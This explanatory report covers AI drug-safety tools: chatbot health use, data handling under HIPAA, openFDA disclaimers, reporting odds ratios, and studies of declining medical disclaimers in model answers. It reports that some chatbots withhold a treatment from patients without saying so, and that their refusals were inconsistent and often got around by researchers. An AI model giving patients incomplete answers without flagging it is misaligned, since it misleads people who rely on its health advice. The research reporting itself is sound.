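# Safeguards in AI tools for medical and drug-safety information: disclaimers, data sent to servers, and limits of use

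## How an AI drug-safety tool works and what it sends

Drug-safety information covers a medicine's side effects, interactions with other medicines, safe doses and contraindications, which are conditions that rule out its use. Patients get this information from doctors, pharmacists, package leaflets and websites, and many now ask chatbots. These are programs built on language models, AI systems trained on text that produce answers word by word. Developers usually attach a disclaimer saying that the output is not professional medical advice, and publish a privacy policy explaining what happens to users' questions. How much the disclaimer and policy protect users depends on the kind of tool and who runs its servers.

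### How many people ask

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, 34% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for health, but only 17% of those 65 and over did (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Older people take the most medicines and so have the most drug interactions to worry about, yet they are the least likely to ask a chatbot about their health. That may be changing, as NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

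Company counts are much larger because they cover the world. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week as of July 2026. In January, the company gave a figure of over 40 million a day, which appeared in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). These two figures don't show growth, since 40 million different people each day would come to 280 million a week. In the United States, a research panel shared a year of ChatGPT conversations with Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project, which provides an outside check. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the 3.4 million conversations, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects.

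Figures for medicines alone are less certain. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, covered in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 46% of recent users had asked about medication side effects. If one adult in four is a user, that is about one adult in nine. YouGov reports 12% for the same activity. It describes this as a share of recent health users, but only 18% gave its most common reason, which suggests that the percentages are based on a wider group. If so, the two surveys roughly agree.

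### Four kinds of tool, one question

Suppose a 67-year-old has taken warfarin, a blood thinner, for years because of an irregular heartbeat. A doctor at a walk-in clinic prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a bladder infection. The patient asks an AI drug-safety tool whether the two drugs are safe together.

Warfarin and sulfamethoxazole have a well-known harmful interaction. The margin between too little warfarin to prevent clots and enough to cause bleeding is narrow, so patients have regular blood tests to keep the dose right. Sulfamethoxazole slows the liver enzyme that clears the more potent form of warfarin. The warfarin level then rises over several days even though the dose hasn't changed, which increases the risk of serious bleeding. Doctors usually choose another antibiotic, but if they can't, they may lower the warfarin dose and repeat the blood test within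 days. A good answer to the patient would therefore be to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before taking the first antibiotic tablet, and to keep taking the warfarin in the meantime.

The simplest tool looks up the official drug label, the document that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for each prescription medicine. The user enters a drug name, and the software returns the label's text, including a section on interactions, without adding anything. But the label is written for clinicians, runs to many pages, and may refer to a drug by a different name from the one the user enters. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for example, is also called co-trimoxazole and sold under brand names such as Bactrim, and a simple search for one name will miss a passage that uses another.

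An interaction checker converts each name on a list of medicines to a standard code, looks up every pair in a database that pharmacists or other editors maintain, and reports the known interactions, usually with a severity grade. The same list gives the same result until the editors change an entry. For warfarin and this antibiotic, a competent checker returns a serious warning. It generally lacks the patient's latest blood test results. It can also report only the pairs that somebody has entered, so an empty result does not show that the medicines are safe together.

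An adverse event report records that a harmful event followed the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Searching these reports for the two drugs and "haemorrhage" would return a number of cases. The patient could not calculate a risk from that number, because the reports do not record how many people took both drugs without harm.

A chatbot writes a new answer to each question. Without documents to draw on, its language model relies on patterns learned in training, and two people who word the same question differently may get different advice. Many products add retrieval, in which software first searches a collection of drug labels or guidelines, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Readers can then check the answer against a source, but retrieval also adds new sources of error, since the search may fetch the wrong passage or the model may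 misstate the right one. Commercial products often combine types of tool. For instance, a chatbot may call an interaction checker and put the result into plain English. Under American law, a product's intended use, which its maker establishes through its claims and design, matters more than what the technology is called.

The choice of tool also determines how much information the patient discloses. A label lookup needs one drug name. An interaction checker needs a list of drugs, but it can work without sending anything if its database is stored on the phone. A chatbot gives better answers when it has more information, which encourages the patient to disclose their age, heart condition, infection and anything else they think is relevant.

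### From the phone to the logs

Suppose the patient types the whole story into a small medication app with a chatbot inside.

The phone sends the text to the app's server, along with an account identifier, a network address that gives a rough location, and usually some details of the device. A copy of the conversation may stay on the phone, readable by anyone who can unlock it. If the developer has included code from an analytics or advertising firm, that code can also send data directly to the firm. Encryption in transit prevents the operator of a café's wifi from reading the text, though the operator can still see which service the phone is contacting. That protection ends at the server, which must decrypt the question to process it.

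The developer runs the app server, typically renting it from a cloud company. The server adds several things to the patient's question: the developer's instructions to the model, the earlier turns of the conversation, any retrieved passages and perhaps a stored profile. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users who connect their medical records can let the chatbot draw on their medications, lab results and recent visits. The model may therefore receive a good deal of information that the patient did not type that day. The developer's engineers can read this material if they have access to the database, and the server commonly stores the conversation so that the patient can scroll back through it. Error logs may also hold fragments.

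The question then goes to the model provider, the company whose computers run the language model. For a small app, this is normally a separate firm that the patient has never dealt with. For ChatGPT, the developer and the provider are the same company. A careful developer forwards no name or email address, so the provider receives a question from an app and cannot readily tell who asked it unless the patient typed a name. The provider's computers need the text in readable form to compute an answer. Providers also commonly check conversations automatically for abuse, and their staff or contractors may read any that are flagged.

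The answer returns by the same route, and each computer along it may keep a copy of both the question and the answer. Retention, meaning how long and in which systems a provider keeps what a user sent, ranges from none under some business contracts to indefinite. Companies usually also encrypt the stored copies, which helps against a thief who steals a disk but does little against an employee or intruder with a valid login.

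When a user disconnects a source of medical records from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details already in a conversation stay there until the user deletes the conversation. Litigants and government agencies could also obtain health questions from stored chats through a subpoena or court order, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*.

### Three ways to fail

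The tool may give a wrong answer. For example, it could list two drugs as safe to take together, and a patient who takes both could find blood in their urine a week later. Better models, better databases and retrieval are all meant to reduce this kind of error, and most tests measure it.

A patient can also misuse a correct answer. A patient who learns that the combination can cause bleeding might stop taking warfarin and lose its protection against stroke. Another might read that doctors can manage the interaction with extra blood tests, then take both drugs without ever arranging a test. A more accurate model would not have helped in either case, though a clearer answer might have.

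It is not well established how often people act on a chatbot's health advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health. Of those 63, 48% had followed the advice and 19% had cross-checked it, both lower rates than for search engines or health websites. The group was small, and chatbots have changed a lot since. SingleCare, which sells prescription discounts, surveyed 1,000 Americans and reports that 49% of AI users had changed how they took a medication because of AI guidance. That figure is probably too high, because the survey was done for marketing and its 46% for use of AI on medication questions exceeds Pew's figure for health questions of every kind. KFF has more solid evidence that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly feel confident they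 can tell true health information from false when it comes from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who use it rarely or never. Feeling confident doesn't show that they can, and it gives patients less reason to call a pharmacist.

The last failure is exposed data, which can happen even when the answer is correct and the patient does the right thing. An advertiser, an intruder or an opposing lawyer could see the question and learn that the patient has a heart condition. A disclaimer about medical advice does not prevent this. Users seem to have mixed feelings about the risk. In the Pew survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of chatbot health users were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

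### Whom HIPAA binds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information only when certain people or organisations hold it, though many Americans assume it applies everywhere. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists three kinds of "covered entity": healthcare providers, health plans, and clearinghouses that convert health data between formats. Providers such as doctors, clinics and pharmacies are covered only if they send information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. Identifiable health information held by an organisation subject to HIPAA is called "protected health information".

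An outside firm that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" under HIPAA, and the hospital must have a written agreement with it. The agreement must set out what the firm has been hired to do and require it to follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The firm is also directly liable to the government for breaking some of those rules. *Who must follow HIPAA*, a federal guidance page, includes companies that transmit protected health information for a provider and need routine access to it as business associates.

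If a patient asks the warfarin question through a chatbot on the hospital's own patient portal, the hospital is a covered entity under HIPAA. The vendor that built the chatbot is its business associate, and so is the model provider the vendor hires, which needs its own agreement. Every company that handles the text has a legal duty to safeguard it and may use it only as the agreements and HIPAA allow. This gives the patient enforceable limits and someone to hold responsible. The text is still on several companies' servers, however, and HIPAA permits a fair number of disclosures, including those under a court order.

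A patient who types the same words into a consumer app usually gets none of this protection, however sensitive the question. The app's developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate of one, so, as HHS puts it, it "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules". Protection comes instead from the company's privacy policy and terms of service, as MedCity News (2026) explains. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that only its own promises bind ChatGPT and that it can change its terms at any time. This slightly overstates the case, because HHS directs app developers to other federal laws that may apply, including the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Commission's Health Breach Notification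 Rule. A company that breaks a promise about health data can get into legal trouble, but these laws leave it wide freedom over what to promise. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection whether a hospital or an app developer holds it.

Medical records can also lose HIPAA protection when a patient asks a hospital to send them to an app the patient has chosen, a case HHS addresses in *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual’s request to transmit...*. If the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA doesn't protect the app's copy, though it still protects the hospital's. If the hospital had supplied the app as part of its own services, the developer would probably be a business associate, and HIPAA would protect both copies. In 2020, a federal court struck down part of the rules on sending records to third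 parties, and HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs* now carries a notice that its guidance applies only where it is consistent with the court's order.

Whether health information can lawfully be sent to a chatbot also depends on who sends it. A patient who tells a consumer chatbot about their own warfarin breaks no rule. If the patient's doctor pastes their notes into the same chatbot to get a summary, the doctor discloses protected health information to a company that has no business associate agreement with the clinic. USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA* calls this "technically, a data breach". The doctor is responsible for the breach because HIPAA applies to the doctor but not to the chatbot company. The doctor can lawfully send the same notes if the clinic buys access to a model under a business associate agreement.

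## openFDA: warnings attached to the data

Many drug-safety tools get their data from openFDA, a free service through which the FDA publishes drug labels, recalls and adverse event reports in a form that software can read. A program sends a request naming a drug to openFDA's application programming interface (API) and gets back structured text that it can search, count or pass to a language model.

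Each openFDA response has a "results" part, which contains the records, and a "meta" part, which contains the number of matches, the date of the last update, the licence and a disclaimer. According to openFDA's *Understanding the API Results*, the disclaimer begins "Do not rely on openFDA to make decisions regarding medical care" and includes the instruction to "assume all results are unvalidated". A 2015 version, which still appears in openFDA's *Download API fields*, describes the service as "a beta research project and not for clinical use".

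The same disclaimer covers prescription drug labels and adverse event reports, although the two are checked very differently. FDA staff review the wording of a prescription drug's label, so the main danger with openFDA's copy is that it may be out of date. Adverse event reports enter the database without extensive checking. Developers have to read the separate documentation to learn the difference.

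Someone who opens an openFDA query in a browser sees the disclaimer above the records. A program normally extracts only the fields it needs, which rarely include the disclaimer. A patient using the app may then see openFDA's figures without its warning, even though nobody decided to hide it.

### How the FDA publishes the reports in 2026

The FDA moved its reports on drugs from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on March 11, 2026, according to its *New safety information or potential signals serious risks identified*. Most AI tools still use the old name. The FDA's launch announcement said AEMS would replace seven databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, as the old systems did.

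Members of the public must accept a disclaimer before they can search AEMS through its dashboard. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes the disclaimer's warning against using the data alone to "establish event rates" or "compare event rates between products". The law firm Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* says the disclaimer could be useful in court, because an expert witness who relies on AEMS will already have acknowledged that the data can't establish causation or incidence.

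An app that queries openFDA can skip that step, and its data may be older. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* still describes quarterly updates that can lag by three months or more, and the FDA still offers quarterly files for download. The agency's plans for AEMS include improved APIs, which could remove this lag.

### Why a count of reports is not a risk

A drug's risk is the number of people it harmed divided by the number who took it, and adverse event reports provide neither number.

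Patients, doctors and pharmacists in the United States can choose whether to report a harmful event, so many events never reach the FDA. Manufacturers must normally pass on to the agency any reports they receive. According to openFDA, publicity and a drug's time on the market influence whether people report an event. The FDA receives more than one report of some events, because a patient and a doctor may both report the same bleed, and updates on a case come in as separate reports.

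The cause of a reported reaction is just as uncertain. A report may list five drugs and three reactions without linking any particular drug to a particular reaction. Whoever files the report can mark a drug as suspect, but nobody validates that opinion. The illness being treated may also have caused the reaction. For example, people take warfarin because they are at risk of a stroke, so some reports that name warfarin will describe strokes it failed to prevent.

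The reports leave out everyone who took a drug without harm, so a drug with 5,000 reports could be far safer than one with 50 if millions of people take the first and a few hundred take the second.

An app that has only the public records can't repeat the FDA's own review. The FDA's reviewers also read a narrative of each case, which the agency withholds from the public to protect privacy, and use it to remove duplicates and judge whether the drug was responsible. The FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* explains that no set number of reports amounts to a new safety concern, and that reviewers often need other sources of data as well.

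Researchers are trying to use language models to help read adverse event reports. FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), which proposes splitting the assessment of each case among several AI agents. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, compared models on a standard scale for judging whether a drug caused an event. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, tested whether models could identify the drug in a report most likely to have caused the event. Even perfect assessments of individual cases would not supply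 the number of people who took the drug, which is missing from the data.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety specialists can't calculate a risk from reports, so they look for drugs with an unusual mix of reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, one of several established methods that *SurVigilance* (2025) lists for this kind of data. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on one drug, 40 of which mention a severe rash, and 100,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 of which mention it.

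| | Reports with the rash | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The odds of finding the rash in a report are 40/960, or about 0.042, for this drug and 1,000/99,000, or about 0.010, for the others. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other:

(a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (1,000/99,000) ≈ 4.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that the rash is no more common in this drug's reports than in the rest. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the counts, runs from about 3.0 to 5.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the higher ratio. A safety reviewer would have good reason to read those 40 reports.

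Every number in the table is a count of reports, so the table alone doesn't show that the drug makes the rash four times as likely. The same four numbers could arise in very different circumstances. Suppose 1 million people took this drug and 100 million took the others. That would mean 40 reports of the rash per million users of this drug and 10 per million users of the others. If both groups report their rashes equally often, and the drugs caused the rashes, this drug does carry four times the risk.

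Now suppose that only 25 million people took the other drugs. Both groups then have 40 rash reports per million users, and this drug is no riskier than the rest. The ratio is still 4.1, because it also depends on reports of other reactions, and users of this drug send in fewer of those (960 per million, against 3,960 for the other drugs).

News coverage can also change the ratio. If a television story prompted 40 more people to report rashes they had already had, the ratio would double to about 8.3.

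The result also depends on which reports the software counts. The Zitnik Lab at Harvard publishes ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that language models can call, including one that calculates this ratio from openFDA data. The lab's *Faers Analytics Tools* gives the example of Cyanokit, a cyanide antidote whose active ingredient is a form of vitamin B12. A search for Cyanokit returns 4,119 reports, but only 238 of them name it, and the rest concern vitamin B12 supplements. Across all 4,119 reports, the ratio for death is 0.287, which makes deaths look unusually rare with the antidote. Across the 238, it is 1.24, with an interval from 0.694 to 2.216, which is too wide to show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because people who receive Cyanokit may well be dying of cyanide poisoning.

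### From a table to a sentence

A language model can easily turn a ratio of 4.1 into "people who take this drug are four times as likely to get a severe rash", which is clear but wrong. A correct sentence might be "Severe rash makes up a larger share of reports for this drug than for others, which is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug causes the rash or how often it happens." This is more than twice as long and sounds less helpful. If the developer has told the model to keep its answers short and simple, the model may well cut the caveat.

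Models don't always get the number right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, tested seven systems on 3,772 questions about drugs, 508 of which came from FAERS. The correct answer to one question, on the number of nausea reports for the heart and blood pressure drug atenolol, was 7,618. The team's own system, DrugClaw, gave 7,619, which the team attributes to the data changing during the day. GPT-5, without tools, answered that it didn't know. Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research, found 0 reports, and another agent, DeepEvidence, found 5,016,555. Both agents had sent plausible queries to openFDA but had failed to put the drug's name in the form it requires. As a result, Biomni's query matched nothing, and DeepEvidence returned the count for every drug in the database.

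The zero is probably the more dangerous error, because it looks like reassurance. It is also easy to produce, because FAERS uses a fixed list of medical terms with British spellings. A search for "bleeding" or "hemorrhage" can come back empty where "haemorrhage" would not. A function in SharedContext's *openfda api*, a guide for AI agents, makes the error harder to spot by converting a "not found" response into a total of zero, so a misspelt drug name looks the same as a drug with no reports. The patient on warfarin could be told that there are no reports of bleeding, which is the drug's best-known danger.

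On the test questions that asked for a specific figure, the better version of DrugClaw scored 0.67 out of 1, GPT-5 alone scored 0.34 and no other agent exceeded 0.28. These margins probably overstate DrugClaw's advantage. Its developers wrote the test using databases that DrugClaw searches, and the agents all ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model that is now dated. The AI judges also gave no usable verdict on about half the answers from one version of DrugClaw, and the main scores exclude those answers. When Wang and colleagues counted them as wrong, DrugClaw's lead over GPT-5 on their overall index fell from about 12 points to between 2 and 4, depending on the judge.

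The test covered the accuracy of the answers and the quality of their sources, but not whether the answers explained what a count means. Another question was how many reports of suicide attempts there were for aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some cases of depression. The correct answer was 1,517, and a system could get full marks for that number alone. But all three illnesses raise the risk of suicide, so there would be many such reports even if the drug had no effect on that risk. A patient who saw only the number might stop taking the drug, which can be dangerous. The FDA's list of limitations for AEMS includes advice to talk to a doctor before stopping or changing a medicine, next to the warnings about duplicates and causation.

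### What developers do about it

The simplest measure is to send the warning with the data. AirnodeHub, a service that passes openFDA records on to other software, includes openFDA's current disclaimer and the date of the last update in every response. BioMCP, which connects language models to biomedical databases, adds an "FDA Data Notice" to its results, and an automated test fails if the notice is missing. The test checks only what BioMCP returns to the model, so the model may still leave the notice out of its answer to the patient.

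Google DeepMind takes a lighter approach in its openFDA "skill", a package of instructions and code for AI agents. Claude Marketplaces' *Openfda Database* listed about 1,500 installations of it. According to the copy in Remote OpenClaw's *openFDA Search and Query*, the agent must prominently tell the user to check openFDA's terms, then save a file recording that it has done so. Once the file exists, the agent doesn't repeat the notice, even months later.

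A general notice also offers little protection against questions the data can't answer. BioMCP's *OpenFDA Integration Guide* tells developers to "always use disclaimers" and to check several sources. But BioMCP's *OpenFDA Example Prompts for AI Agents* includes a sample question comparing two leukaemia drugs, imatinib and dasatinib, with a focus on "serious events and their frequencies". Adverse event reports don't contain these frequencies, and the AEMS disclaimer specifically warns against comparing rates between products.

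ToolUniverse has more specific warnings. A language model reads a description of each tool before using it, and the developers use these descriptions to explain what the figures can't support. The Zitnik Lab's *Fda Drug Adverse Event Tools* gives the example of vasopressin, a hormone used as a drug, which has 4,676 reports but 5,430 recorded outcomes because one report can cover several reactions. The description warns that dividing the "Fatal" outcomes by the total does not give a death rate. Another tool counts reports that mention any drug on a list. For warfarin and the antibiotic, it would include people who took only one of them, so its description directs the model to a different tool for combinations. When the model compares two drugs, the software returns the number of cases behind each ratio and adds a caution if either number is below 25.

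These warnings are more useful than a general disclaimer because they apply to the specific figure, and the model can use them to run a better search. But they are long and technical, and the patient sees only what the model includes in its answer. The tool descriptions are also not consistently cautious. The description of a tool that tracks reports over time gives the example of a 25% rise in reports of gastrointestinal bleeding with ibuprofen from 2015 to 2025, and recommends the tool for following how a safety signal develops. Such a rise could reflect growth in reporting overall.

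A developer can have the app, rather than the model, print the caveat with each figure. Under "40 reports mention this reaction," the app would always show "Reports do not show that the drug caused it or how common it is." The model could not remove this line, but the explanation it writes around the figure could still contradict it.

A link to the drug's label is more useful to a patient than a count of reports, because labels usually include rates from clinical trials, in which researchers know how many people took the drug and can often compare them with people who didn't. DrugClaw's answers include links to the original records, so a pharmacist can check them. Trials are often too small to detect rare reactions, though, which is a large part of why the FDA collects reports. A reaction that appears in many reports but not on the label could be a newly discovered harm or a false alarm,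 and the label and the count aren't enough to tell which.

Developers should avoid ranking drugs by their number of reports. openFDA notes that many drugs appear often in the data simply because many people take them, so widely used drugs would tend to look the most dangerous. A patient who chose the drug with the fewest reports might end up with the newest one, which doctors know the least about. A caveat under the list would not fix this, because the order itself is misleading.

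## Disclaimers in chatbot answers: how common, where required, and whether they work

openFDA attaches the same warning to every response, but a chatbot's answer contains one only if the model writes it or the developer's software adds it. Whether the patient on warfarin reads "I am not a doctor" therefore depends on the company that trained the model and on the app around it.

### From one answer in four to one in a hundred

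Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often AI models included disclaimers when given 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek had released the models from 2022 to 2025. Sources differ on how many were tested. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) gives 15, while Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* gives 18 for the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. The preprint lists 17 models that answered text questions and 14 that read images.

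The questions came from common online searches, and a physician reviewed them. There were 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines and their interactions, mental health, and test results. The images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Every model received every question and image three times because its answers can vary between attempts. The team ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in the results are the models' release years.

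An answer counted as having a disclaimer if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The team searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewed answers by hand. Advice to see a doctor did not count because it does not describe the model's limits.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, put a disclaimer in 26.3% of its text answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. A straight line fitted to these four figures falls by 8.1 percentage points a year.

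The 2024 average depends heavily on one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If that average weights each model equally, as the 2023 and 2025 averages do, the other eight models from 2024 averaged only about 1.3%. Most developers had nearly stopped including disclaimers by then, and Google did the same with its 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included them in 2.1% of its answers. Among the other 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them in 1.8% of its answers, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

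The decline barely affected questions about medicines, because almost none of those answers had disclaimers to begin with. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on medication safety and interactions. The 2023 and 2025 models attached none to their answers about medicines. Over the whole period, the rate for medicines was 2.5%, the lowest of the five categories, compared with 14.1% for symptoms and treatment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may concentrate on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate the danger of errors about drugs and tests. A question about two drugs may also look more like a request for a fact, and less like a request for a diagnosis, than a question about pain does.

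For images, the team reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the preprint's details. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they did not see any fixed notice that a consumer app displays.

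### Newer models mostly send people to a doctor

Disclaimers appear more common when a count includes advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real questions from online consultation sites in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the reader to consult a medical professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, told patients outright to see a doctor in 89% of its answers.

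Much of that gap comes from different definitions, but the questions also differed. Reis and colleagues used only questions about undiagnosed symptoms and excluded anyone already being treated for the complaint, so the warfarin question would not have qualified. They also recorded only the strongest advice in each answer. A disclaimer followed by a referral therefore counted as a referral, and their results can't show how many answers contained both.

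*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, separates disclaimers from referrals to a professional. It covers 35,055 answers from 41 models to 19 invented mental health cases. Another language model classified 85% of the answers as advising the user to consult a professional and 11% as stating that the chatbot was not a doctor or not qualified. Human coders checked 200 of the answers. They agreed fairly well with each other and with the classifying model about disclaimers, but less well about referrals, which they found in 74% of answers, compared with the model's 85%.

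The 11% isn't evidence that disclaimers have come back since 2025, because mental health answers had more of them to begin with and a few models account for much of the total. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. The table shows the rates for the newest model from each developer in the audit, on cases written in the patient's voice.

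| Model | Advises seeing a professional | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 1% |

xAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in early 2025, and Grok 4.6 gives them to patients 40% of the time, although on different questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 62% for patients, against 1% for the later Gemini 3.7 Flash.

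Disclaimers were most common, at 21%, when the user asked whether the model would recommend any medications. Sharma and colleagues found the fewest disclaimers on questions about medicines, but their questions were about drug safety, whereas these users were in effect asking for a prescription. Neither result is much help in predicting how a 2026 model would answer the question about warfarin and the antibiotic.

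Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as a clinician's note, a relative's description and a patient's own account. Models advised seeing a professional in 95% of their answers to relatives and patients but in 66% of their answers to clinicians. They included disclaimers in 14% and 6% of those answers, respectively. Fewer precautions are sensible if the user really is a clinician, but a patient who pastes in a discharge letter may look like one and could also get fewer. The audit can't show how likely that is, because the clinician's version differed from the others in both style and speaker.

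### Four places to state a limit

A developer can state a limit in the terms of use, which patients accept when opening an account and need not see again. OpenAI's terms, for example, include a rule on advice that normally requires a licence. Such statements have mainly legal uses. The phrase "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" can help keep a product outside medical device rules, whether or not patients read it.

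An app can make a disclaimer more visible by showing it in a fixed line under the text box or beside each answer, but the notice is the same for every question, and the company decides how prominent to make it. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, include advice on when to consult an expert. Gregory reports in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

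A disclaimer within the answer can be specific to the question. A model that has just explained a warfarin interaction can add that it doesn't have the patient's latest blood test results, which is more informative than "I am an AI". The disclaimer also stays with the text if the patient copies the answer into a message to a relative. However, the model has to generate it each time, and its behavior may change with the next release.

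Finally, the model can refuse to answer, or answer and refer the patient to someone else. Refusals can be inconsistent. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that whether chatbots gave homeopathic remedies depended more on which chatbot was asked, and on what date, than on the complaint. The researchers often got around the refusals.

A model's answer to a patient may also leave out a treatment with no sign that anything is missing. Flathers and colleagues tested this with lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the user asked an open question about what to do, models recommended the drug in 92% of their answers to clinicians and 18% of their answers to patients.

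### Whether fewer disclaimers is a bad thing

One argument for dropping disclaimers is that people tend to stop noticing a warning that is always there (habituation). If "I am not a doctor" appears in answers about both dry skin and black stools on warfarin, it can't help the patient tell which is urgent. Referrals can lose their effect in the same way. Reis and colleagues judged 77 of their 227 questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to start with. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still told most of those patients to see a doctor. All four models did give more urgent advice for more serious cases, so their referrals still carried some information. But unnecessary referrals can add to the load on health services, as Reis and colleagues point out.

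Sharma and colleagues found that the image models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the models had improved. Newer models are generally more accurate and also have fewer disclaimers, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Companies could argue that better answers need fewer warnings, but higher average accuracy doesn't help the patient who gets one of the remaining wrong answers.

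The better argument is that specific warnings have replaced general ones. Flathers and colleagues found 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, for a patient with generalised anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit on its use or explained that the drug was not a first choice. Such advice is more useful than a general disclaimer about the chatbot.

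But unlike a disclaimer, a specific warning depends on the model getting the facts right. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the patient that the two drugs are safe together and adds, "See a doctor if you notice any bleeding." Both Reis and colleagues and Flathers and colleagues would count this as a referral, but the patient would still take the antibiotic and would call a doctor only after the harm had begun. A sentence saying that the chatbot may have missed an interaction would at least give the patient a reason to check first. This is the main reason to keep some statement about the model's limits, even in an answer full of good advice.

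Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the question is. They argue that people may take fluent, authoritative text for advice that a clinician has approved. Companies have a commercial reason to resist. Pat Pataranutaporn, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher who studies how people use AI, told MIT Technology Review that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and increases use. But disclaimers may be necessary to limit companies' liability, according to the homeopathy study. The study adds that inconsistent disclaimers probably do little for patients' health.

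### California's rule for AI-written clinic messages

According to Morton's report on the Sharma study, no consistent, enforceable rule across jurisdictions requires medical disclaimers in AI answers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires a disclaimer when health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information", which means information about a patient's health. An AI-written message that explains a warfarin patient's blood test result needs a disclaimer, for example, but messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters don't.

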